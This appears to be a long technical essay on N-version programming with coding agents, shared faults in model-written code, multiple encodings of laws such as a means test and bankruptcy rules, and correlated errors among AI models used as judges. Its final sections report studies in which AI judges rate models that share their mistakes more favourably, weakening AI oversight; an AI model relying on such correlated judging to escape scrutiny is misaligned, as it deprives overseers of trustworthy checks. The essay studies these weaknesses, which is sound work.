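Most of the joint failures seem to come from one geometric mistake. Three of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program has to compute the smallest circle that encloses the points. For two of these conditions, many of the agents' programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger.

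A circle of radius 5 centered at (5, 0) encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't. The two circles differ only when one angle of the triangle is greater than 90 degrees. In one of the two affected conditions, an error about one set of points also has no effect if another set really doesn't fit. A version can therefore contain the fault and fail only rarely.

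The fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools, but none of the eleven accepted programs from Codex failed.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but that explanation doesn't fit the circle fault. The condition in the 1986 document is whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle" of a given radius, and that wording has only one meaning.

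The conditions about angles are a better example of a weak specification. Its glossary lets the programmer measure an angle clockwise or anticlockwise. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compare numbers to only six digits, so the methods give different answers in borderline cases. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro were counted as failures for this reason, although the specification allowed either method.

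### What the vote removed

The 48 versions can form 17,296 groups of three. A majority vote within each group reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The published figures show where the improvement came from. In 121 pairs, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Sixteen versions with identical failures would form 120 such pairs, and one separate pair would make 121. Within each of the three languages, versions failed together on 419 inputs, so the sixteen presumably share those. The other figures fit if two more versions, including the very poor one, failed on the same 419 inputs and on others as well, which would bring the number of versions failing on those inputs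 to 18.

If so, a group of three gets the 419 inputs wrong whenever at least two of its members belong to the 18. The number of such groups is

C(18, 2) × 30 + C(18, 3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406,

and the average number of failures over all groups is

5,406 × 419 / 17,296 ≈ 131.

With 17 versions in the cluster the average would be 119, and with 19 it would be 144. The separate pair seems to share ten other failures, which adds 46 groups that fail ten times each. The average is then 130.99, exactly as published, and 11,844 groups never fail, which is also the published number. (The Shape of Code counts between 424 and 426 joint failures in each language instead of 419, which would hardly change the result.)

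| Average per million inputs | One version | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| Failures on all other inputs | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures outside the shared block but barely reduced those within it. One very poor program caused nine-tenths of the failures outside the block. Without that program, a single version would fail 173 times on average and a vote of three would fail 123 times, only a 1.4-fold improvement. In 1986, voting still brought an elevenfold improvement after the worst program was excluded.

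In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ is 18/48, or 0.375, on each of the 419 inputs. Adding versions at that level reduces the chance of failure slowly, since a vote of three is wrong on such an input with probability 0.31 and a vote of five with probability 0.27. If all 48 versions had failed independently at their actual rates, an average vote of three would have failed about 0.3 times in a million inputs instead of 131.

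A customer who bought three of these versions at random would have a 31% chance of getting a system that fails on 419 inputs in a million. Otherwise, the customer would almost certainly get one that never failed in the test. No actual group of three fails 131 times.

Comparing the outputs would have protected this customer better than voting on them. In 816 of the groups, or 4.7%, all the versions come from the cluster. In every other group that contains any of the 18, the versions would disagree on the 419 inputs, and anyone who investigated could find the fault. With a trusted reference program, more testing would also have worked. A version that fails on these 419 inputs has a 92% chance of passing 200 random cases, but only a 1.5% chance of passing 10,000.

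The improvement from voting depends heavily on how many versions happened to contain this one fault. If six had contained it instead of 18, a vote among three versions would have failed about 16 times on average. Each combination of model and language produced a single program, and the researchers expect another run to change the exact counts. The specification has been public since 1986, so the models' training data may have included it or programs written for it.

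### Two hundred and twenty-four problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used many small tasks instead of one larger one. They started with 1,651 programming contest problems and kept 224, mostly by leaving out those that were too easy, too hard or too short. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages. The prompt was a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning or a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts at every combination.

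The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

To find out whether two programs tended to fail the same tests, they compared the overlap with what chance would produce. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, chance gives an average of

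F₁F₂ / T

shared failures. Two programs that each fail two of ten tests should therefore share 0.4 failures. The actual overlap was on average about two standard deviations above the chance level on ordinary tests and more than three above it on edge cases.

The researchers counted a group of programs as solving a problem only if the majority passed every test. By this measure, reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. The 0.88 probably leaves out the edge cases, since about a third of the retained programs failed at least one test. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain the researchers calculated for independent failures, and voting among five achieved 44%.

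| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From one kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, while changing the prompt hardly helped at all. Even asking for an unconventional solution had little effect on how the code was written or which tests it failed. For each of the twelve models, a vote among three programs achieved a larger share of the possible gain when it included other models' programs than when all three came from the same model.

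The gain also depended on which models wrote the programs. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. With one pair of weak models, a vote of five programs did worse than a single program. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this result if most versions fail on the same input.

No pair of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. A developer who knows which model is best for a task would therefore do better to use it alone. On an unfamiliar task, the developer may not know which model is best, and a mixture offers some protection against a bad choice.

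The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring where the values lay in it. Other mistakes came mostly from certain models. Four of the twelve models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow on large inputs.

In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Tockey (2026) suggests that programs from different models share faults because human programmers tend to make the same mistakes and the models learn from code that contains them. In the same exchange, Thomas (2026) hopes for further research before anyone claims that versions from several models are good enough for safety applications. Another study, summarised in *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026),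 also found that errors in model-written code cluster, and that mixing models helps but does not solve the problem.

The 0.43 can reflect differences in difficulty between tests as well as similarity between the models, because the calculation treats every test of a given kind as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty alone can produce more joint failures than such a baseline predicts. The gap between one model and several is better evidence that a model repeats its own mistakes.

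The formula also overestimates the gain under independence. For three programs that each fail two of ten tests, it gives a 33% chance that the majority vote passes all ten. The true chance is 21% if each program's two failures fall on random tests. Such programs would score only about 0.6 on the researchers' scale even if they failed independently, so a score of 0.43 is closer to independence than it looks.

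Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a best case for diversity because they are short and precise and have one correct behaviour. They argue that if programs aren't diverse there, they are unlikely to be diverse in larger systems. They may be right about the effect of ambiguity, but a larger task also leaves more room for different designs, as Avizienis argued about the 1986 problem. The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The study left out the largest models, partly because of cost, and those it included, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, were no longer among the best by late 2026.

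### Newer models as checkers

Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 used newer models to test whether a model can check existing work. They did not measure how often versions written separately by these models fail together.

A check may repeat the mistake it is supposed to find. An earlier tool, *Galápagos* (2024), has a language model rewrite existing C code and then verifies that each variant is equivalent to the original. According to Nogueira and colleagues, such variants can help against faults in a compiler. They can't help against a mistake in the original program, because an equivalent program has the same mistake.

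Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, shows that models also copy mistakes when nobody wants them to. The software in this case compared two catalogues of objects in space and counted the objects listed as in orbit in one and as gone in the other. As a safeguard, it counted them twice, with code in two different languages, and got 932 both times. A check against the objects' full histories gave a better figure of 220. Both pieces of code used the same list of status codes that meant "gone" and treated every other code as "in orbit", including one that only records that a spacecraft has docked with another.

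People had written that software, and Rovai then showed the faulty code to three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) and asked each for a second way to calculate the number. In 72 of 75 trials, the new program also returned 932. The results were almost the same whether the request asked for an independent calculation or forbade shared code. Of the 30 programs written with the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, 29 still returned 932. A comment in one of these described the program as derived straight from the documentation. Only one of the 75 programs, written by Opus 5.5, would have exposed the mistake, because it stopped and listed the codes it could not classify.

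The experiment used one task and one family of models. The models were also given the faulty code, which the rules of N-version programming would forbid, but a busy office might well ask for a second opinion on its software in the same way. To get a separate version, the office would have to give the agent the source documents and withhold the existing program.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, separated the checker from the builder. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, such as a room-booking system, five times each from precise specifications. All fifteen programs passed every test, which left no real failures to study, so the researchers planted 46 faults in correct programs and measured how many faults different sets of tests detected.

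The builder's own tests detected 85% of the faults on average. A second instance of the same Claude model, which wrote its first tests from the specification before seeing the program, detected 95%. GPT-5.5, working the same way, detected 85% and caught no fault more often than the second Claude instance. Using a model from another company added nothing here, although changing the model had helped most with the contest problems. Only one pair of models was compared, so the result may just mean that GPT-5.5 was weaker at this task.

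The separate checks also raised false alarms. Even after the researchers allowed for a defect in their own test software, tests from the second instance of Claude would have blocked eight of the fifteen correct programs. Most of the mistaken tests required behaviour that the specification left open. But when the researchers deliberately left five points open in one specification, the second instance raised two of them in most of its runs, while the builder raised neither.

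## Several encodings of one law

Knight and Leveson could count coincident failures because they had a reference program to check each output against. An agency that turns a statute into software has no such reference, because only a court can settle what the words mean, and it may not do so for years. An Australian agency can't send a court its draft program for approval, because the constitution lets judges rule only where some immediate right, duty or liability is at stake. Until a court rules, the program is an *encoded interpretation*, one reading of a legal rule fixed in software and applied to every case.

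### Slips, misreadings and open questions

Suppose the invented means test is now a statute, and separate teams encode it. Their programs can differ for three reasons.

A programmer may make a slip, such as writing a loop that starts at the second week and adds up only three weeks' wages instead of the intended four. The program then accepts a worker who earns $420 a week, even though the worker's monthly income of $1,820 is over the limit. The programmer will admit the mistake and correct it when someone points it out.

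A programmer may also misread a clear rule. Version B divides by the number of paydays, as its author intended, but the text requires dividing by four even if some weeks brought no pay. To correct the error, the author has to reread the text, which is clear enough that no judge needs to interpret it.

Or the statute may leave a question open. The means test excludes "one-off payments" but does not define them. Suppose an employer pays a $200 bonus every December. A programmer could defensibly treat it as a one-off payment because it is separate from the weekly wage, or as regular income because it comes every year. A worker on $380 a week who claims just after receiving the bonus has a monthly income of $1,647 if it is excluded and $1,863 if it is counted, so the worker's benefit depends on which reading the programmer chose.

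A version with a slip or misreading is wrong even if every other version agrees with it, because the text determines the right answer. A majority vote is a way to find that answer if most programmers get the rule right. With the December bonus, there is no failure to count until a court rules. Suppose 70% of programmers would exclude the bonus. If a court later agrees with them, the difficulty θ of these claims was 0.3, and a vote of three was wrong with probability 0.216. If the court disagrees, θ was 0.7, and the same vote was wrong with probability 0.784, even though the programs and their outputs are identical.

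Before the ruling, the majority reading shows only how programmers tend to interpret the phrase. That is some evidence of its ordinary meaning, which Australian courts usually adopt. But the courts also consider the Act's context and purpose, which sometimes lead them to a different meaning.

Disagreement, unlike failure, can be counted without a ruling. Two of these programmers would treat the bonus differently with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, whichever reading is right. But the rate of disagreement doesn't reveal how often two programs are wrong together. For two programs that give yes-or-no answers and each fail with probability p,

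P(disagree) = 2p − 2P(both fail).

If two programs disagree on 20% of claims, they might each fail on 10% and never on the same ones, or they might each fail on 50%, including 40% on which both fail. Nobody can tell these cases apart without a reference answer, so wide disagreement among encodings of a law is no evidence that they fail independently.

### Fifty-two ways to issue a speeding ticket

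In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a chapter of the book *Robot Law*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how programmers encode speed limits, which seem to need no interpretation. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers, working without collaborating, each wrote a program that compared a car's recorded speed over an hour-long commute with the speed limits and issued mock tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

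Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks for the task. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another had to implement its intent, and a third had a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

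Much of the difficulty came from deciding what counted as a single offence, which had never been necessary under traffic law. A police officer who stops a speeding car normally writes one ticket. A sensor in the car produces a continuous stream of readings, and the programmers had to decide whether a hundred consecutive readings over the limit were one offence or a hundred. They also had to decide whether to allow a margin, as most officers do. The car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to that speed.

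The experiment measured disagreement, part of which the researchers created by giving the groups different instructions. It could not measure shared error, because nobody had established the correct number of tickets. The enormous range does not mean that the programmers made many unrelated choices, because on a long, fast drive a program that counts readings will issue hundreds of tickets where a program that counts continuous stretches issues one. If a court decided that each stretch is a single offence, every program that counted readings would be wrong on the same drives.

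Shay and her colleagues recommended a written specification and rigorous testing to limit the variation. A specification limits it because its writers make each choice once for all the programmers.

### Three encodings of a copyright law

People with no legal training wrote the speeding programs. In late 2020, researchers in Australia gave a similar job to three legally trained research assistants, who translated parts of the country's Copyright Act into a language for logical rules. In the first week they encoded four exceptions to copyright, including the one for research or study, without contact with one another. In the second week they met for two hours to agree on the basic terms, then separately encoded other sections. A term in this language is a statement that can be true or false, such as "is a person".

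The researchers then calculated how many terms and rules each pair of encoders had in common, as a share of the average number the two wrote. They did this for the files as submitted and again after standardising names and tenses and repairing rules that would not run.

| Average similarity between two encoders | Terms | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as submitted | 4.27% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 39.62% | 16.85% |
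| Week 2, as submitted | 57.64% | 1.01% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 84.86% | 38.72% |

These figures compare the rules the encoders wrote, not the results those rules would give. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or as two rules with the same effect, so three encodings could have no rules in common and still give the same result in every case. The study is also very small, and because the sections changed between the weeks, it can't show exactly how much the meeting helped.

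Some of the differences were legally significant. One encoder combined "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The Act lists five matters to which regard "shall be had" when deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. One of the three encoders wrote them as ordinary facts instead of obligations.

The meeting made the encodings more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. If the three had agreed on a single term for research and study, their similarity score would have risen and all three encodings would have had the same defect. The experiment measured a kind of disagreement but, like the one on speeding, did not measure shared error.

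### Fifteen bankruptcy tools

Better evidence of shared misreadings comes from the University of Michigan. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams the same short excerpt from American bankruptcy law. The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including child support, alimony, debts from fraud, and the repayment of educational benefits unless this would cause "undue hardship". Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that questions debtors and predicts whether the excerpt applies to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student.

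The courts all agree on one point in the excerpt, that each debt has to be considered separately. Someone with a fraud debt and a student loan therefore needs an answer about each. Only two of the fifteen tools handled this correctly, one from each type of team.

Several teams made the same mistakes. More than one concluded that people could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school. A member of one of these teams said this didn't seem right but appeared to be what the text meant. Other teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy, so their tools stopped asking questions as soon as a debtor mentioned child support. The tools would not tell a debtor who also had a student loan that bankruptcy might cancel the loan.

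Voting would be a poor remedy for this. The fifteen tools can form 455 groups of three, and only 13 of those groups contain both correct tools. In the other 97%, at least two of the three tools are faulty. A vote could still protect some debtors, because a tool that goes wrong on a fraud debt may be right about child support. The number is unknown because Escher and colleagues tested every tool on hypothetical debtors but did not report how often different tools failed on the same one. They described shared misreadings, but their results cannot show whether the tools failed together more often than chance would predict.

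The meaning of "undue hardship" is unsettled because American courts have interpreted it in two ways. Most federal appeals courts require a debtor to prove three things, including that repaying the loan would make even a "minimal" standard of living impossible. Two use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. None of the teams made up only of computer scientists recognised that the phrase was ambiguous. Six of the nine passed it on to the debtor as a question, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left hardship out altogether.

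The law students all saw the problem, but five of the six mixed teams solved it by making the courts' standards stricter. Many replaced the minimal standard of living with the federal poverty line, even though courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. They thought a program needed sharp categories, and this belief pushed them all towards refusing relief. Keeping teams apart won't remove this cause of correlated error, because people who have never met may share a belief about what computers can handle.

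The developers' confidence did not reflect the quality of their tools. Fifteen of the nineteen computer scientists, but none of the six law students, were willing to let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case. Escher and colleagues caution against extending their findings to companies with large budgets and long schedules. A few hours is a short time to learn bankruptcy law, but every team finished early.

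Language models now do some of this work too. One group of researchers had a model convert data breach notification laws from 13 American states into code, then ran 21 tests on each provision they sampled. They took the correct answers from their own annotations of the laws. Such tests measure how far the code departs from one reading, not how often separate encodings disagree or share a mistake. If the annotators misread a provision, a model that misreads it the same way will pass.

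### Instructions that every version copies

These programmers could all consult the law itself, but programmers in government often work from somebody else's account of it. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legislation, describes how lawyers in French agencies read the statutes and write a detailed specification that includes their interpretations. Programmers in another department then turn the specification into code, often without going back to the statute. If such an agency hired three teams of programmers, all three programs would encode the same lawyers' interpretations. *Catala* proposes instead that a lawyer and a programmer work side by side on one file that contains both the legal text and the code.

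The Michigan experiment shows that instructions can quickly take the place of the law. Most of the law students wrote outlines for their partners, and one drew a flowchart. The flowchart ended the questions once a debtor reported a fraud debt, so any programmer who followed it would have left out advice on student loans. On another team, the law student noticed that the tool was skipping a question. The computer scientist replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team left the tool unchanged.

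An unclear instruction is less dangerous to a system with several versions than a clear but wrong one. Bishop reports that in the PODS reactor project, every fault found by comparing the three programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. The three teams had filled the gaps in different ways. Five of the faults affected one version and two affected two, so at least one version always gave a different result. When an instruction is clear and wrong, competent teams will all follow it. Bishop warns that too much reliance on software diversity may then produce only "high conformity to the wrong specification".

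Tests can spread a mistake in the same way. When researchers repeated the PODS comparison, they found that the original programs, which they had considered perfect, shared a fault that came from an incorrect acceptance test. An agency runs the same risk if one lawyer writes both the specification and the test claims, because a program that repeats the lawyer's misreading will pass every test.

### Robodebt with three teams

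Robodebt's instruction to spread annual income evenly over the year was clear, and three teams that followed it would all have repeated the error. Their results might have differed by a few dollars because a year is slightly longer than 26 fortnights. A clarification would then have made the three programs agree to the cent, but they would all still have contained the error.

Suppose the teams had instead received the social security legislation and the tax office's annual income figures, with instructions to work out who had been overpaid. Under the legislation, entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, and an annual total does not show when a person earned the money. A careful team would have reported that it couldn't do the job without payslips. Another might well have divided the annual figure by 26, the obvious approach when no other figure is available. All three teams could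 have made this error because they had the same annual data. But one refusal would have been enough to expose the problem, provided that officials investigated it and didn't treat it as a minority vote.

Using different data, a form of functional diversity, would have been a more dependable check than using different programmers. A version that worked from payslips for even a small sample of people would have found no income in some fortnights to which the averaging versions assigned substantial income.

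The government already had a second opinion. According to the Royal Commission's final report, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Escher and colleagues cite later research that found the developers could have followed standards put forward by lawyers and state officials, but preferred an efficient design that saved money. No court settled the matter until November 2019, when the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared one woman's debt invalid. Extra versions could have produced more warnings, but officials had already disregarded the lawyers' advice.

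### Finding unsettled law

A more attentive agency could use separate encodings to find open questions in the law before a program is used to decide everybody's claims. The agency would give each team the statute without an official interpretation, run all the programs on past claims, and have a lawyer examine every type of claim on which the results differ. If the cause is a slip or a misreading, the programmers correct it. If both readings are defensible, the agency has found a gap in the law. It can ask the legislature to fill the gap, or adopt one reading and publish that choice so that people who lose by it know there is a decision to challenge.

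In the means test, a single claimant with a December bonus would be enough to show that nobody had defined "one-off payment". The speeding programs likewise showed that nobody had defined what counts as one offence. The PODS researchers were looking for faults, but one discrepancy they found might not have been a fault, since the program's behaviour followed from a reasonable interpretation of the specification.

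Cost used to be a serious obstacle to encoding a law several times. By one anecdotal estimate, a proficient person encodes four or five pages of legislation a day, and few agencies would pay for that three times. Coding agents could make extra encodings almost free. They may also find gaps directly, as the second instance of Claude did in Sion and April's experiment.

Disagreement between outputs can be a false alarm here too, but the open questions it fails to reveal are more worrying. Six of the bankruptcy teams had their tools ask the debtor about "undue hardship" without deciding what the phrase meant. If the same debtor used all six tools and answered that question the same way each time, nothing about the phrase would make the outputs differ. Comparing outputs can reveal an open question only if at least two teams have answered it differently.

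The agency can also have the encoders record every term they were unsure about, which takes little extra work. The Australian encoders put an asterisk and a note beside vague expressions such as "sufficient acknowledgement", so that a person would decide those points. If three encoders all mark the same phrase, the agency learns that it is vague even though their programs agree. The method still relies on the encoders to notice the vagueness, and none of the Michigan teams without a law student did.

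### Choosing the law by vote

The objection to going further and letting the programs vote on what the law means is that officials would be making legal decisions without giving reasons. Suppose two teams' programs exclude the December bonus and one includes it. The agency accepts the claim by majority vote, and so interprets the statute without anyone considering why the legislature excluded one-off payments. In Australia, only the courts can interpret a statute conclusively. A claimant who loses such a vote can still go to court, but may not know that the programs disagreed.

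Majority voting is a weak basis for choosing between readings of a law, because the majority depends on whom the agency happened to hire. Programmers from a payroll company may think of an annual bonus as ordinary pay, while those from a benefits office may not. Replacing one programmer could therefore change how the law is applied to thousands of people. An agency with a single program also relies on one programmer's reading, and it is fair to use a provisional answer while a claim is pending. But an official who sees both readings can compare them with the purpose of the Act, pick one and take responsibility for the choice. The objection to voting on open questions therefore doesn't rule out comparing the programs to find them.

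Unanimity raises a different problem, since it may come from a shared misreading. The more common the misreading is, the less an agency should trust a unanimous answer. If 30% of programmers would skip unpaid weeks, three separate teams all get the affected claims wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027 and all get them right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. When the three agree, there is a 7% chance that they are all wrong. If 60% would skip the unpaid weeks, the probabilities are 0.216 and 0.064, and a unanimous answer is wrong 77% of the time. The agency sees the same agreement in both cases and does not know which percentage applies. In the Michigan results, thirteen of fifteen tools were faulty, which suggests that the percentage can be high when programmers interpret law by themselves.

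Researchers could measure shared misreadings directly using provisions that courts have since interpreted. Separate teams would encode the text as it stood before the ruling. The researchers would then check the programs against the judgment and count joint failures as Knight and Leveson did. Provisions that end up in court are probably harder than most, so the results would exaggerate the problem for ordinary rules. The test would also be difficult to run fairly on language models, which may have been trained on the judgment.

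## Several AI models judging one case

An agency could also give every claim to several language models instead of using a program. Each model would read the rule and the claimant's payslips and decide whether the claimant qualifies, and the agency would follow the majority. The models would be the versions, and the vote would protect claimants only if the models made mistakes on different claims. Most of the evidence on this comes from benchmarks, sets of test questions with an answer key that serves as the reference program.

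### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, their errors are independent, and their wrong answers are spread evenly across the three wrong options. Both are right on 810 questions. Both are wrong on ten, and they pick the same wrong option on about three of those. They therefore agree on 81% of the questions, mostly because both are right. Under the same assumptions, two models that are each right 60% of the time agree on only 41%, so a higher agreement rate can reflect higher accuracy rather than a connection between the models.

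*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) grouped 15 models by how often they chose the same option on 305 legal questions. The four most accurate models formed a tight cluster, although each came from a different company. One would expect any four accurate models to cluster this way, so the result doesn't show that they make the same mistakes.

When two models both get a question wrong, how often they give the same answer also depends on the number of options. If they pick among the wrong answers at random, they match a third of the time with four options and a ninth of the time with ten. On a yes-or-no question they always match, because there is only one wrong answer. Accepting or refusing a claim is a question of this kind, so the relevant measure is how often both models are wrong.

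To remove the effect of accuracy, researchers often look only at questions that both models got wrong and count how often the wrong answers match. But mistakes in the answer key can distort this measure. Suppose the key lists a wrong option as correct for 2% of the questions. Two good models will usually both choose the true answer to those questions, and their matching answers will be counted as a shared mistake.

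| Two independent models, four options | Each 60% accurate | Each 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all questions | 41% | 81% |
| Agreement when both are wrong, correct key | 33% | 33% |
| Agreement when both are wrong, 2% of key wrong | 35% | 68% |

The faulty answer key doubles the apparent rate of shared mistakes for the accurate pair but hardly changes it for the weaker pair, which makes plenty of real mistakes. A finding that better models make more similar errors could therefore come partly from flaws in the test.

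Manrique and colleagues found such faults among the ten questions that the fewest models got right. One had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Others were ambiguous, concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree, or depended on a document the models were not given. Marking can also go wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that an automatic marker had misread long answers, which changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

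Another approach ignores which wrong answer a model gives and measures how far the failures themselves are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong as

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is the formula for two known versions, P₁P₂ + Cov, with the covariance expressed through a correlation. If one model is wrong on 10% of cases and the other on 5%, they are both wrong on 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent and on about 2.5% when ρ is 0.3. The figure can never exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model.

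### Hundreds of models in pairs

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Two sets of answers came from public leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark scores. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For a third set, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand.

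On Helm, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the chance level. Two Helm models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Since these shared mistakes covered about 22% of all questions, a few errors in the answer key cannot explain them.

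The chance levels assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. But test questions usually include a wrong answer that looks right, and two models may both choose it without having much else in common. The 60% is therefore not a pure measure of how alike the models are, though a user who relies on both still gets the wrong answer, whatever the cause.

A shared origin made a modest difference. On Hugging Face, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture, other things being equal. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a larger effect. The researchers' regression for Helm predicts the 60% already mentioned for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% for two models that are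 each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

The résumé ratings showed the same tendency. Measured against the human ratings, the errors of two models of average accuracy had a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was higher for more accurate models. But the human ratings can be wrong too. If a researcher underrated a good résumé, every model that rated it correctly would appear to have made the same error.

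Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy in a different way. They compare the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected if their errors were independent:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, the expected agreement is

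a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

A score (κ) of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. If two models are each 90% accurate and agree on 88% of four-option questions, their expected agreement is 81.3%, so κ is 0.36. Two models that are each 60% accurate and agree on only 62% of questions have almost the same score, 0.35. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities the models assign to the options. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, the measure treats the models as nearly alike, although their top answers differ.

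Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models scored higher for similarity. A faulty answer key would affect this result too, but less. With 2% of the key wrong, the independent models in the table above would score 0.01 at 60% accuracy and 0.14 at 90% accuracy.

Similar errors also distort AI judging, in which one model assesses another's work. Kim and colleagues marked each model's answers against those of a judge model instead of the answer key. The judge counted shared mistakes as correct, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

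Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family correct and 67% of those from a Llama model, but on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

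In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm use a model to rank the applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked its model at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same people. Some applicants deserve to be left out because they don't fit the job. The calculation ignores vacancies and applicants' choices between offers, which also affect their welfare.

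### How many opinions a panel contains

If several AI judges score a case and an agency averages the scores, there is a simple way to express how much the correlation costs. Suppose each of n scores has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of the scores then has an error with variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the errors were independent, the average of m scores would have an error with variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

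m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The effective number of judges never exceeds 1/ρ, however many there are. The formula also leaves out any constant bias the judges share. If every judge scores ten points too high, the average will also be ten points too high.

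In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer for each pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

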